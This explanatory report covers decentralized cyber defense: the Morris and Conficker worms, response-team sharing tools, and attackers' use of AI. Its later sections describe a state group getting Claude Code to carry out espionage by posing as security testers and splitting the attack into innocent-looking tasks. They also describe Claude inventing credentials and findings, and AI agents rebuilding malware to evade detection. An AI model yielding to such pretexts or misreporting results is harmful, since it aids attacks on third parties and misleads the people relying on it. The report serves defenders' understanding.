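# How decentralized groups coordinate defense against adversaries who use AI at scale

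## Who defends without a central command, and what AI changes for the attacker

In decentralized defense, independent groups protect computers, software or public information by sharing warnings and effort, without a common chain of command. Much of the internet's everyday protection works this way. The groups are often small, and much of their work is slow because someone has to decide whether each report of an attack is real, then persuade a company, a platform or several thousand strangers to act. AI models let attackers automate more of their work, including tasks that used to need a skilled person, such as writing a believable letter. Wentworth (2026), in *The Organizations on the Front Lines of a Safer Internet Need Our Help*, described the defending nonprofits and volunteers as increasingly "outnumbered and outspent". Wentworth heads the Internet Society, which was opening a grant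 program for such groups at the time, so the phrase is partly an appeal for money.

The oldest kind of group is the computer emergency response team, or CERT, which handles attacks for a country, company or community. Many teams call themselves CSIRTs (computer security incident response teams) instead, largely because Carnegie Mellon University holds a trademark on "CERT" in several countries. AUSCERT's *Computer Emergency Response Teams in 2026* (2026) reports more than 800 teams in FIRST, their international forum. Some national teams can compel regulated companies to report incidents, but teams funded by members' subscriptions, such as AUSCERT in Australia, have little authority over anyone. Other defenders include open-source maintainers, who look after software that anyone may use and change, often without pay. Security help desks assist activists, journalists and charities. Fact-checkers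 examine claims and images in circulation, and volunteer moderators decide what stays up on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit.

### The worm of 1988

The first CERT was a response to the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet with no human help. GAO (1989), the auditing office of the US Congress, found that the first reports came in at 9 p.m. Eastern time on November 2, 1988, and that by early morning the worm had reached thousands of computers on a network of some 60,000. The usual figure of 6,000 infections is shaky. It reportedly came from an estimate that the worm had hit a tenth of MIT's machines, which someone then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000.

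Nobody ran the internet, and people who found the 1988 Morris worm did not know whom to tell. Researchers at Los Alamos received conflicting fixes and had no Unix specialist on site to say which one to trust. Many sites disconnected, which protected them but made it harder for news of the fixes to reach them. Even so, university experts cleared the worm from most sites in about two days. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, credited two teams, at Berkeley and MIT, who took the program apart and shared what they found. An "old boy network" of Unix experts then spread the repairs by email and phone.

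Two people at DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had created the original network, spent 72 hours answering queries and did not want to do it again. One of them, William Scherlis, proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team", according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). By mid-November DARPA had set up the first CERT, with five people at Carnegie Mellon and more than 100 specialists on call. The team could only make recommendations. In its announcement, DARPA (1988) argued that no single organization could keep enough expertise in house, so solutions "must come from an organized community response of experts". GAO approved of the new team but thought it was not enough, and wanted a federal focal point to set security policy for the whole internet.

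### Four steps and exposure time

In defense without a central command, somebody has to notice the attack, verify that it is real, warn those at risk, and act to block it. Exposure time is the total time these four steps take, from the start of the attack until something effectively stops it. The security writer Winn Schwartau proposed it as a measure of risk, arguing that detection and reaction can be timed, whereas nobody can measure how strong a protective barrier is.

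Noticing the Morris worm took very little time because it overloaded machines. Verification took most of a day. By Thursday, November 3, experts had identified the two software flaws that the worm used, and by late that night the Berkeley group had posted patches for both. Most sites were clean by Friday evening, but some had still not reconnected almost a month later.

Noticing an attack faster may reduce exposure time only slightly if the later steps remain slow. In an invented example, a volunteer group needs 6 hours to notice a fake banking site, 20 to verify it and 4 to warn others, and the company that hosts the site takes another 42 to remove it, for a total exposure time of 72 hours. An AI detector that spots such sites in six minutes would make noticing sixty times faster, but exposure time would fall only to 66.1 hours, or about 8 percent. Halving the hosting company's delay would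 save 21 hours, but the volunteers do not control that delay.

The sum assumes that each step begins after the previous one ends, but steps sometimes overlap. For example, the sites that disconnected themselves in 1988 did so before anyone had verified much. This gave them more time to respond, but they lost their own connection.

### Triage and the queue

A fast detector can make things worse if it sends the people who verify reports more than they can read. Triage means deciding which reports are real and which to handle first, and queueing theory gives a rough idea of when it breaks down. Suppose a team can handle 10 reports a week and receives an average of *r*. In the simplest standard model, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* derives, a report spends an average of 1/(10 − *r*) weeks with the team, including waiting time.

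| Reports arriving per week | Average time with the team | Average number on hand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 10 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

An increase from 8 reports a week to 9.5, less than a fifth, quadruples the average delay to two weeks. Almost all of that time is waiting, because handling a report still takes a tenth of a week. A team cannot save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one, so when there is almost no slack, the backlog from one bad week takes many ordinary weeks to clear. At 12 arrivals a week it never clears, and after a year the team has about 100 unread reports. A small increase in capacity can also shorten the delay considerably. At 9.5 arrivals a week, handling 11 reports per week instead of 10 cuts the average delay from two weeks to under five days.

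The formula makes assumptions that don't hold for real teams. It assumes that reports arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate; that handling times also vary at random; and that one handler takes reports from a single queue in order of arrival. Its results are long-run averages, which a short surge never reaches. In practice, reports of one campaign come in bunches, which makes waits longer. Teams also sort reports by urgency, which gets urgent cases seen sooner but makes the rest wait longer, adds no capacity, and takes time itself. The exact numbers therefore mean little, but the steep climb near full load still applies, since *The M/M/1 system* describes it as characteristic of almost every queueing system.

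An opponent can therefore hurt such a team without deceiving it, by flooding it with more reports, messages or content than it can check. Flooding can also happen without anyone intending it. Open-source maintainers, for example, have been flooded with AI-generated reports of software flaws.

Volunteers had trouble with verification well before that. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which a security specialist founded in March 2020 to pool warnings about pandemic-themed attacks, passed 4,000 members in three months. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined it openly as researchers and measured what it produced (*Helping hands*, 2022). At first volunteers checked each suspicious domain name by hand. The organizers then automated the check through VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of 84 security scanners. If 10 or more scanners flagged a domain, it went onto the public blocklist,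 and if fewer than 4 did, the system dropped it. Domains in between went to a small pool of volunteers, who probably could not keep up.

Only 5.14 percent of the domains in the members' sharing group reached the blocklist. False alarms were rare (3 in a sample of 250, though most of the sampled sites were already offline). The drawback was that the filter favored threats many scanners had already caught, while the coalition aimed to find the ones they had missed. A tool that let every member help with the checking arrived in June, after activity had peaked at the end of March.

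### Why groups do too little

The coalition was also short of contributors. Of the 738 users in its sharing group, 47 submitted anything, and ten people made 90 percent of the contributions. Economists would expect something like this, because a blocklist that anyone may use is a public good. Each user can free ride, enjoying the protection while leaving the work to others.

Suppose ten charities would each lose $1,000 if a shared warning system failed, and one more hour of work, costing $50, would cut the chance of failure by one percentage point. The hour is worth $10 to each charity and $100 to all ten together, so the group would gain from paying for it. But a charity that considers only its own finances will not pay $50 for a $10 benefit.

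How bad the problem gets depends on how individual efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* took three cases from the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 work, and Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) matched them to security work.

In a total-effort task, the result depends on everyone's combined effort. Testing software for flaws is an example, since every extra tester may find something. In Varian's model, each member stops when more effort is no longer worth it to them, ignoring the benefit to others. The member who gains most relative to cost does all the work, and the total is still too low. The model's simple payoffs produce this extreme outcome, but ten people out of 738 is not so far from it.

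The result of a weakest-link task depends on whoever does the least. One careless programmer can leave a hole in a program that colleagues wrote well. GAO described how, in the weeks after the Morris worm, intruders got into the Mitre Corporation through a flaw for which Berkeley had already sent out a patch. Mitre's staff had patched many of their computers, but the intruders came in through one they had missed. Free riding is less tempting in these tasks because others' effort can't make up for a member's neglect. If all members have the same costs and stakes, Varian finds that voluntary effort can match the ideal level. But careful work is wasted if others are careless, so a group can also settle at a low level of effort, with each member doing only as much as they expect from the rest. When costs differ, each new member could be a very weak link, so groups become less reliable as they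 grow, whereas in total-effort tasks they become more reliable. Anderson and Moore concluded that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, better programmers.

Best-shot tasks need only one success. Once somebody had analyzed the Morris worm and written a working patch, every site could use it, and a hundred weaker attempts would have added nothing. One risk is that each capable person assumes someone else is already doing the work. The work may also fall to the person who cares most, even when someone else could do it far more easily.

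People behave somewhat better than the theory predicts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three kinds of task and found the least free riding in weakest-link tasks and the most in best-shot ones. The coalition's numbers also call for caution, because many silent members may have had nothing to report. Bouwman and colleagues point to the same lopsided pattern in open-source software, which still gets written.

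Varian's remedies are fines and liability rules, and both need an authority to impose them. Groups without a central command have to rely on reputation, habit and persuasion.

### What AI gives the attacker

Varian ends with a note on adversaries, in which one defender faces one attacker. The outcome depends on each side's cost of effort relative to what it stands to gain. If the defender has the lower ratio, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make as much effort as it can while the attacker keeps attacking. AI lowers the attacker's costs, but it also lowers the defender's wherever defenders can afford it and trust its output, so Varian's model does not determine which side gains. The model also treats the defense as a single player, so it overstates the strength of a loose network with free riders.

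Cheaper attacks strain the defense in three ways, each affecting a different part of it. One is volume. An attacker who can produce a thousand different messages or false reports for the price of ten pushes the people who verify them toward the limit of their capacity, where even a small increase in workload causes long delays.

Speed is a separate problem. A single fast attack adds almost nothing to any defender's queue, but it does its damage while the defenders are still working through their four steps, so an exposure time that was once tolerable becomes too long. Google's threat analysts describe AI agents that carry out rapid breaches with very little human involvement, according to OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026).

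Finally, software can now pass as a person, which threatens the trust that loose groups depend on. The COVID-19 coalition let anyone join its main chat. It admitted over 100 "vetted volunteers" to private channels after checking their identity through their social media profiles, which was a reasonable test in 2020. A language model can now fill such a profile with years of plausible posts and converse convincingly afterwards.

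### Six questions for every case

A worm, a poisoned software package and a faked video have little in common technically. The same six questions apply to the defense against each of them:

- Who noticed? It may have been a paid analyst, an automated detector, or a user whose machine was running slowly.
- How did anyone verify it? This covers who did the checking, by what test, and how many reports they could handle.
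- How did the warning spread? Defenders need a coordination channel, such as a mailing list, issue thread, tip line or chat. Often they pass along indicators, which are shareable traces of an attack such as a domain name, a file fingerprint or an account name.
- Who could act? The enforcement point is the body that can actually stop the harm, for instance a registry that removes a package or a platform that labels a post. It is often not the group that found the problem.
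- How long did it take, in total and at each step?
- What did the opponent do to the defenders themselves? Flooding, impersonation and harassment all belong here. In 1988 the worm's only effect of this kind was to drive sites off the network that carried the fixes, and the Berkeley team complained more about the reporters.

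## The Conficker worm: a volunteer coalition against an automated opponent, 2008–2010

The Conficker worm appeared on November 21, 2008, twenty years after the much smaller Morris worm, and still nobody was in charge of stopping it. No AI was involved, but the worm spread through Windows computers without human help, and its unknown author kept releasing new versions to counter the defenders' latest moves. It infected millions of machines, although Microsoft had issued a patch four weeks before it appeared. In January 2009 the security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

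The Conficker Working Group, a coalition of researchers, companies and domain name operators, mounted the defense, with many members working at night and on weekends. The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a "lessons learned" review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members and had them correct the draft, so the review is close to a self-assessment.

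### A new list of names every day

Conficker's machines formed a botnet, a network of infected computers that its owner controls remotely. If the machines all contact one fixed address for instructions, defenders can cut off the owner's control by shutting that address down. Symantec, the antivirus company, described this weakness when it explained the worm's design. Conficker avoided it by generating a new set of addresses every day.

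Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) took the worm's code apart at the research institute SRI and described how it worked in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*. The worm got the date from a well-known website such as Google or Yahoo and fed it into a formula whose output looks random but is always the same for the same starting value. It turned the output into 250 nonsense domain names, each with an ending such as .com or .info. Every infected machine therefore generated the same 250 names and tried them all several times that day. The worm's author could run the formula in advance, register one of the names, and leave new software there for the machines to collect.

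A second version, released on December 29, used different constants to generate another 250 names a day, bringing the total to 500 across eight domain endings, or top-level domains.

Several researchers easily worked out the formula, and anyone who had it could register the domain names first. Researchers who did so couldn't give the infected machines orders, because the worm only accepted files that carried its author's digital signature. But they could direct the machines' calls to a sinkhole, a server that records which machines contact it and sends nothing back. The defenders had to register every name, every day, because the author needed only one to reach the machines.

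### Getting ahead of the list

Defenders noticed the worm within hours but took much longer to act. On November 20, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing SRI's sensors, which was close to normal. The number began to rise at 6 p.m. and had reached 115,000 an hour by 9 the next morning.

The security firm FireEye had already tried registering a botnet's names first. In late 2008 it kept the owners of another botnet, Srizbi, out for about two weeks before the money ran out. By January 2009 another firm, Support Intelligence, was registering Conficker's 500 names a day at its own expense. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), an account from ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the world's domain names, describes this method as unsustainable and as an "unreasonable and precarious burden on a single individual". In a report excerpted in CircleID's *The Story of Conficker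 and the Industry Response* (2009), Microsoft calculated that buying the names at retail would have cost thousands of dollars a day indefinitely.

Blocking the names depended on the registries, which keep the master list for each domain ending and can withhold a name. Three companies, VeriSign, Neustar and Afilias, managed all five endings that the worm's first version used. On January 28 the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks botnets, started a mailing list with nine people. Neustar asked ICANN to waive its registration fees for the Conficker names, and ICANN agreed, though it had never received such a request. On February 3 ICANN, the three registries, Microsoft, the FBI and several researchers met in Atlanta during a conference already taking place there. They agreed that researchers would generate the daily lists of names and the registries would block them.

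The group announced itself on February 12, 83 days after the worm appeared. By then the group held every domain name the worm would generate over the next ten days. For most of those 83 days, the worm's author could have sent the infected machines almost any code, and nobody knows why so little happened.

### From 500 names to 50,000

The author responded within weeks. A member noticed that a decoy machine infected with the second version had received new code, as Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran reported in *Conficker C Analysis* (2009). The new version, which Microsoft called D and most others called C, would generate 50,000 names a day from April 1. It spread them over 110 endings, nearly all of them country domains that the worm had not used before. (The Rendon Group gives 116 in some places, but its own table and the other technical accounts give 110.)

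Because the older versions were still running, the defenders had to cover 50,500 domain names a day, up from 500. At an assumed retail price of $8 a name, the cost of registering them all would have risen from $4,000 to $404,000 a day, or about $147 million a year. The worm's author could generate a longer list at almost no expense.

Nobody paid that bill, because the registries did the blocking themselves and ICANN waived its fees. The 50,000 names a day were divided among 110 domain endings, or about 455 each, which a registry can handle with a script. Afilias alone had blocked about 300,000 names by the time InternetNews.com published *Conficker's Real Lesson*. Persuading operators in over 100 countries to take part, with about four weeks' notice, was harder. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency with all of them, and some of its contact details were wrong. One registry took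 the request as a threat. Others wanted a court order, which was difficult because the list changed every day.

Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) overstates the cooperation when it reports that all 110 operators had agreed to take part by April 1. Piscitello and the Rendon Group both describe a few holdouts, although the Rendon Group also found that the coalition blocked every domain name that day.

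Some of the work could not be automated. The new domain names were shorter, so more of them matched websites that already existed. The Honeynet Project, a nonprofit research group, counted 150 to 200 such matches a day. Somebody had to check whether each site was legitimate and warn its owner that many infected machines were about to contact it. If each check took ten minutes, the checks would require 25 to 33 hours of work a day.

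Blocking domain names was also a weakest-link task in Varian's sense, since one missed name could let the worm's author regain control of infected machines. Between February 12 and the end of March, the two older versions generated about 24,000 names. The group missed two or three of them (the Rendon Group gives both figures), or roughly one in ten thousand. Nearly a million machines still moved to the new version, some of them before the known misses, and on March 19 one member wrote that the group had "lost the battle."

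The longer list also made it harder for the author to reach infected machines. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so if it chose them at random, a single registered name would reach about 1 percent of the machines. Reaching half of them in a day would have taken about 69 names. Some members suspected that the list was meant to keep them busy, and that the real danger was a feature that let infected machines pass updates directly to one another.

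April 1 passed quietly, although many journalists had predicted a catastrophe. About a week later, the worm's author used its peer-to-peer channel to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on infected computers. The working group could not stop this through the domain registries, because the channel did not rely on domain names.

### Trust without authority

The group's early members mostly knew one another. One of them estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the names would also appear on the lists of similar earlier efforts. These existing ties helped the group start quickly but made it hard for outsiders to join. A researcher who joined more than a month late recalled that "nobody invited us", and another expert stayed away for the same reason.

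By late March the mailing list had at least 300 people on it, and some worried that the worm's author was one of them. The group split into subgroups for tasks such as code analysis, blocking and sinkhole data, and vetted people again for each one. About a dozen people made the main decisions by consensus. Microsoft's T.J. Campana led the group at first and Neustar's Rodney Joffe led it later, but neither could give orders. One member said, "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Members credited consensus with keeping commercial rivals in the group, but it also left nobody clearly responsible for double-checking the lists.

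But the coalition had considerable power over outsiders. Registries took down sites that matched the list and looked suspicious, without involving a regulator. They shut down a few legitimate sites by mistake and restored them promptly. Some analysts believed that the Chinese authorities, who had agreed to help sooner than expected, simply took over domain names that already had owners.

The US government was mostly absent as an institution. Members briefed the FBI, the Pentagon and intelligence agencies through personal contacts, without coordinating with one another. Staff from US-CERT, the national response team, joined the list only in mid-March. Police agencies from several countries followed the discussions but would not or could not contribute formally. Members complained that officials took information without sharing any, and that they had presented members' research word for word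 in classified briefings without credit. The missing credit was also a security problem, because an analyst who sees the same finding twice may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. The US government did fund SRI's analysis of the worm's code, which the defense depended on.

### The machines nobody cleaned

Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed considered it a success that the coalition had kept the worm's author from controlling the botnet. The evidence after March 2009 supports this for the two older versions, but the claim is weaker for version C, given what happened in April. The Rendon Group also noted that the author did not seem to have tried very hard. Publicity may have scared the author off, or the money from the fake antivirus software may have been enough. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million people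 bought the program, and that police in several countries arrested members of the ring behind it in 2011.

Members were much harder on their attempts to clean infected machines, which they called an "absolute failure" and "barely even touched". The counts bear them out:

| Date | Estimated infections | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2008 | 1 to 1.5 million | SRI, cited by The Rendon Group |
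| Early 2009 | under 1 million (first version) and under 3 million (second) | Porras and colleagues |
| October 2009 | about 7 million | Shadowserver, cited by Piscitello |
| Late 2009 | 5 to 13 million (first two versions) | The Rendon Group |
| 2014 | nearly 1 million | Asghari and colleagues |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Sinkholes record internet addresses, and a home connection in Germany, for example, typically got a new address every day, so one machine could be counted seven times in a week. Many machines may also share one address, which would make the count too low. Version C was always smaller, and fell from over a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 that December.

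Asghari and colleagues corrected for changing IP addresses and found that infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010, long after the working group had cut the machines off. In the median country, infections then fell by 37 percent a year. At that rate, a botnet of six million machines would still have nearly a million four years later. Several countries had set up national centers that helped internet providers notify infected customers, but infections there fell no faster than elsewhere. There were so few of these countries that the comparison could easily miss a modest effect.

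The blocking may have made cleaning less urgent. Internet providers had to pay to contact customers, and some may have decided that a botnet nobody controlled wasn't worth the expense. But the infected machines were still open to other attackers. About 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a later and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in records of Conficker infections. In a day-by-day comparison, the overlap was 6 percent.

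Much of the other trouble came from a lack of money and limits on sharing data. The group had no budget, and several members thought that two or three paid staff might have prevented some of the March errors. Nobody reimbursed the registries for their costs, and some country operators later stopped blocking version C's domain names. Georgia Tech stored the sinkhole data as a neutral party among competitors, but some companies restricted the use of their share. Others had a reason to keep such data to themselves, since a list of infected customers helps sell cleaning services. Many members thought that researchers had made too little use of the available data.

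### When defenders cannot see the next move

The group's method worked because the formula was fixed and its only changing input was the date. Once researchers had the code, they could calculate the names the worm would use as far ahead as they liked. The group sent registries lists covering several months, and Kaspersky Lab, an antivirus company, calculated a year's worth of names for a service that looks up web addresses. A name blocked in advance had effectively no exposure time. The advance notice also left enough time for delays caused by misunderstandings, legal reviews and a Chinese public holiday.

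If the list of domain names had depended on something unpredictable, such as the day's headlines, the defenders would have had hours rather than weeks to block every name. That is too little time to get a court order or coordinate 110 registries. The worm's author would have had to wait for the headlines too, but would then have needed only one name. Defenders likewise have no advance schedule for the worms that now spread through open-source software packages.

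An opponent can also become less predictable by rewriting the code. Conficker's author released five versions in under five months, and a change to the formula made the defenders' existing lists incomplete. SRI published its first analysis of version C on March 8, four days after the discovery date Microsoft gives, and the defenders still had more than three weeks before the new list took effect. With AI, an author might issue a new version every day and have it take effect immediately. AI can also speed up the analysis, so the technical contest might stay fairly even, but it may not speed up the work of persuading a foreign registry to act on a stranger's list.

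Some of that persuasion can happen in advance. After Conficker, ICANN created a formal procedure for registries to request contract waivers in an emergency and began collecting a security contact for each country domain. It also proposed a permanent response team for the domain name system. Chris Disspain, who ran Australia's registry, suspected ICANN had published its Conficker review mainly to justify that team. The members who spoke to the Rendon Group preferred small groups that form as needed, with shared tools and a little paid help. None of them wanted a standing organization to manage every threat.

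That arrangement depends on enough experts being free when the next threat arrives. The Rendon Group asked several members whether they could have handled two Conficker-sized threats at once. One thought they would have found a way, and another said there was "no chance". A third thought it had already happened, and that Zeus, a program criminals used to steal banking details, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

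## Incident response teams and AI-assisted intrusions

The Conficker group formed for one emergency, but standing response teams handle most attacks and have to deal with several at once. FIRST, the international forum for these teams, reported 387 members in 83 countries (FIRST, 2017). *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (SecurityBrief, 2026) lists more than 820 members in over 110 countries by January 2026, and SecurityBrief later reported 837 in 115. Members include national teams and teams at companies such as Google, Airbus and Samsung. A new team needs two existing members to sponsor it, which formalizes the personal ties that held the Conficker group together. FIRST runs training and publishes common standards, but it can't give its members orders.

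A 2016 EU law set up the CSIRTs Network, which links member states' national teams with CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions. Information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs, connect organizations in one industry, such as banking or energy. AUSCERT points out that single-sector teams know their sector's systems well and have their members' trust, but are less able to see how sectors depend on one another. If an attacker uses the same server against a bank and a hospital, each sector's team may see only one minor incident until someone shares the server's address between them.

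Some of this work still depends on people's spare time. FIRST's Threat Intel Coalition, a volunteer group that helps civil society, returned in 2026 from what FIRST called "an involuntary period of hibernation" and applied for a grant to hire staff.

### How one indicator travels

Suppose a hospital's IT staff find a computer contacting a domain name that nobody recognizes. They send their sector's sharing center the domain name and a fingerprint of the file that made the connection. An analyst there enters both into MISP, a free threat-sharing program maintained by CIRCL, a response team in Luxembourg.

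MISP groups the indicators from one incident into an "event" and looks for earlier events that contain the same ones. A bank may have reported the same domain last week, for example. The software also compares new entries with lists of well-known harmless addresses, because malicious programs often contact a site like Google to check that they are online. Without this comparison, a hurried analyst could tell 200 organizations to block Google.

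The analyst then chooses whether to keep the event among the organizations that use the center's own MISP server or let linked servers copy it too. Each copy arrives with a narrower sharing setting, so the event stops spreading after a step or two unless someone widens it. A national team that receives a copy can load the domain into its detection systems. If it finds a match, it can record a "sighting" to let the others know that the attacker is still using that domain.

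The event also carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST maintains:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organization's clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
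| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Nothing enforces these labels. MISP controls which servers get a copy, but anyone who can read it can forward it, and the main penalty is that others stop sharing with that person. Nervous victims are willing to report because the labels limit sharing, but those limits leave some people unwarned. If the hospital fears publicity and chooses TLP:AMBER+STRICT, the center's staff may use the domain in their own defenses but may not tell the bank. The labels can also be misunderstood, and in autumn 2026 FIRST announced worked use cases to help people apply them.

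### How much the feeds miss

Many organizations also receive indicators from feeds, regularly updated lists that may be free or paid. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and 8 of malware fingerprints. Most entries appeared on only one feed, and larger feeds were not reliably better. The study also checked feeds against records from a network telescope, a block of unused addresses where nearly all incoming traffic is suspicious. The feeds had missed the great majority of the machines that the telescope caught scanning the internet.

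In *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman and colleagues compared expensive feeds from two leading commercial vendors with each other and with four large open feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 attacker groups that both vendors tracked, the average overlap was 2.5 to 4 percent. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it a month later than the other on average.

Low overlap can mean that each vendor sees only a small part of attackers' activity. If the two vendors had observed an attacking group's activity independently, an overlap of 4 percent would suggest that each had found about 4 percent of the group's indicators. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by checking how many fish in a second catch carry a tag from the first. But the vendors have different customers in different places, which lowers the overlap and makes their coverage look worse than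 it is. These differences also make combining feeds more worthwhile. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds and found that poor coverage bothered them less than expected, and that they mostly wanted to save their analysts' time.

A newer study, *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence: Does It Really Help?* (2024), is a little more encouraging about speed. Jin and colleagues collected about 6 million shared records from ten public sources, dated 2014 to 2023. About 72 percent of the malicious web addresses appeared in these sources no later than on VirusTotal, the scanning service that the COVID-19 coalition used. Malware fingerprints appeared much later, and fewer than one in a thousand indicators came with a rule for detecting the attack. All three studies measure what the feeds contained, so none shows how many attacks the sharing prevented.

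### A campaign that the AI company noticed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, detected a spying operation that used its service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labeled GTG-1002. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary security-testing tools and directed it at about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

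The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, and a person then spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result. At those rates, one operator could in principle supervise between 6 and 120 such sequences at once.

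In practice the number would have been lower, because Claude made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to verify its claims.

During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It published its report in November, about two months after it first detected the activity. The company could act quickly because it both detected the attackers and could ban their accounts, but a ban only stops an attacker from using Claude. Anthropic found signs that the attackers had passed their access to other teams, and only the victims could remove those teams from their networks.

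Independent researchers objected that the report contained no indicators. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without indicators, an organization cannot check whether the same tools or computers appear in its own records, and so cannot infer that the same attacker has been there. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint. CyberScoop reported that he also said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that outsiders had little way to validate the account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, calling the account "a marketing stunt".

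The point about off-the-shelf techniques doesn't contradict Anthropic, which wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and that the new part was having an AI coordinate them. It is harder to verify that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, because only Anthropic has the logs. The missing indicators matter most for a decentralized defense. Anthropic could warn the targets it found, but it sees only what people do with Claude, and it gave everyone else no way to check. MITRE, a US nonprofit, has since added the campaign to ATT&CK, its catalog of attackers' methods. The entry helps teams recognize the approach, but it doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's account.

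### What attackers ask for

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) give a broader picture from the same company in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done and matched it to techniques in the ATT&CK catalog, which produced 13,873 observations.

Most attackers used Claude to help them prepare. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to develop malware, and about 65 percent used it to disguise files or information. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Those 54 had a higher average risk score than the rest.

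The risk score adds up the threat the user poses, how much the AI contributed and the possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also conclude that the number of such attackers is growing, but this sample can't establish that because they picked the accounts that had enough detail to analyze. The scores are Anthropic's own and measure how worrying an account looked, not how many attacks succeeded.

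GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100, but it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them by linking the techniques into one mostly automatic operation. The ATT&CK catalog has no entry for this linking, so defenders who use its terms to describe attacks to one another would leave out the most important part. Anthropic is discussing changes to the catalog with MITRE.

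### When the malware rebuilds itself

In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had used AI to develop a working exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that has no patch yet. The exploit bypassed two-factor login in a popular open-source administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it widely. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes this as the first confirmed case. Google told the software's developer, which issued a patch. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that Google's discovery may have prevented the attack, although the criminals had made mistakes that probably hindered them.

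Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In the most troubling case for people who share indicators, a Russian-linked spying group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware. When one had, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognized it.

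Suppose an attacker hits 30 organizations from the same server, three a day for ten days. If the first victim's warning takes two days to reach everyone, it arrives in time for 24 of them. If the attacker changes servers every day, the warning helps only if it arrives within hours. Attackers could always change their servers and files, but somebody had to do the work each time, and detection was useful partly because it forced them to do it. AI removes much of that work. Anthropic concluded that attackers can now change faster than defenders can add new detections, but qualified this with "at least in theory."

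Some indicators should stay useful longer than others. The Russian-linked group could test its programs against commercial products but not against a detection rule it had never seen. This is an argument for sharing rules under restricted labels like TLP:AMBER. Old indicators also remain useful for finding past break-ins, if the victim still has the logs. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual review by Google's incident response business Mandiant, describes intruders who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many organizations delete their logs after 90 days.

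Kutscher recommends that defenders stop relying only on fixed indicators and look for unusual behavior, such as an account that suddenly downloads thousands of files. Attackers can't vary this behavior as easily, because they still have to take the files. But rules for detecting it are harder to share than fixed indicators such as domain names, because what counts as unusual differs between organizations. Recipients have to adapt the rules and deal with false alarms.

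Anthropic included indicators for several of the 2026 cases, which partly answers the earlier criticism. But attackers may be getting harder for it to identify. A politically motivated hacker who spent a month attacking European political parties and media accessed Claude only with stolen keys, so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners. Another group switched to its victims' keys as soon as it found them.

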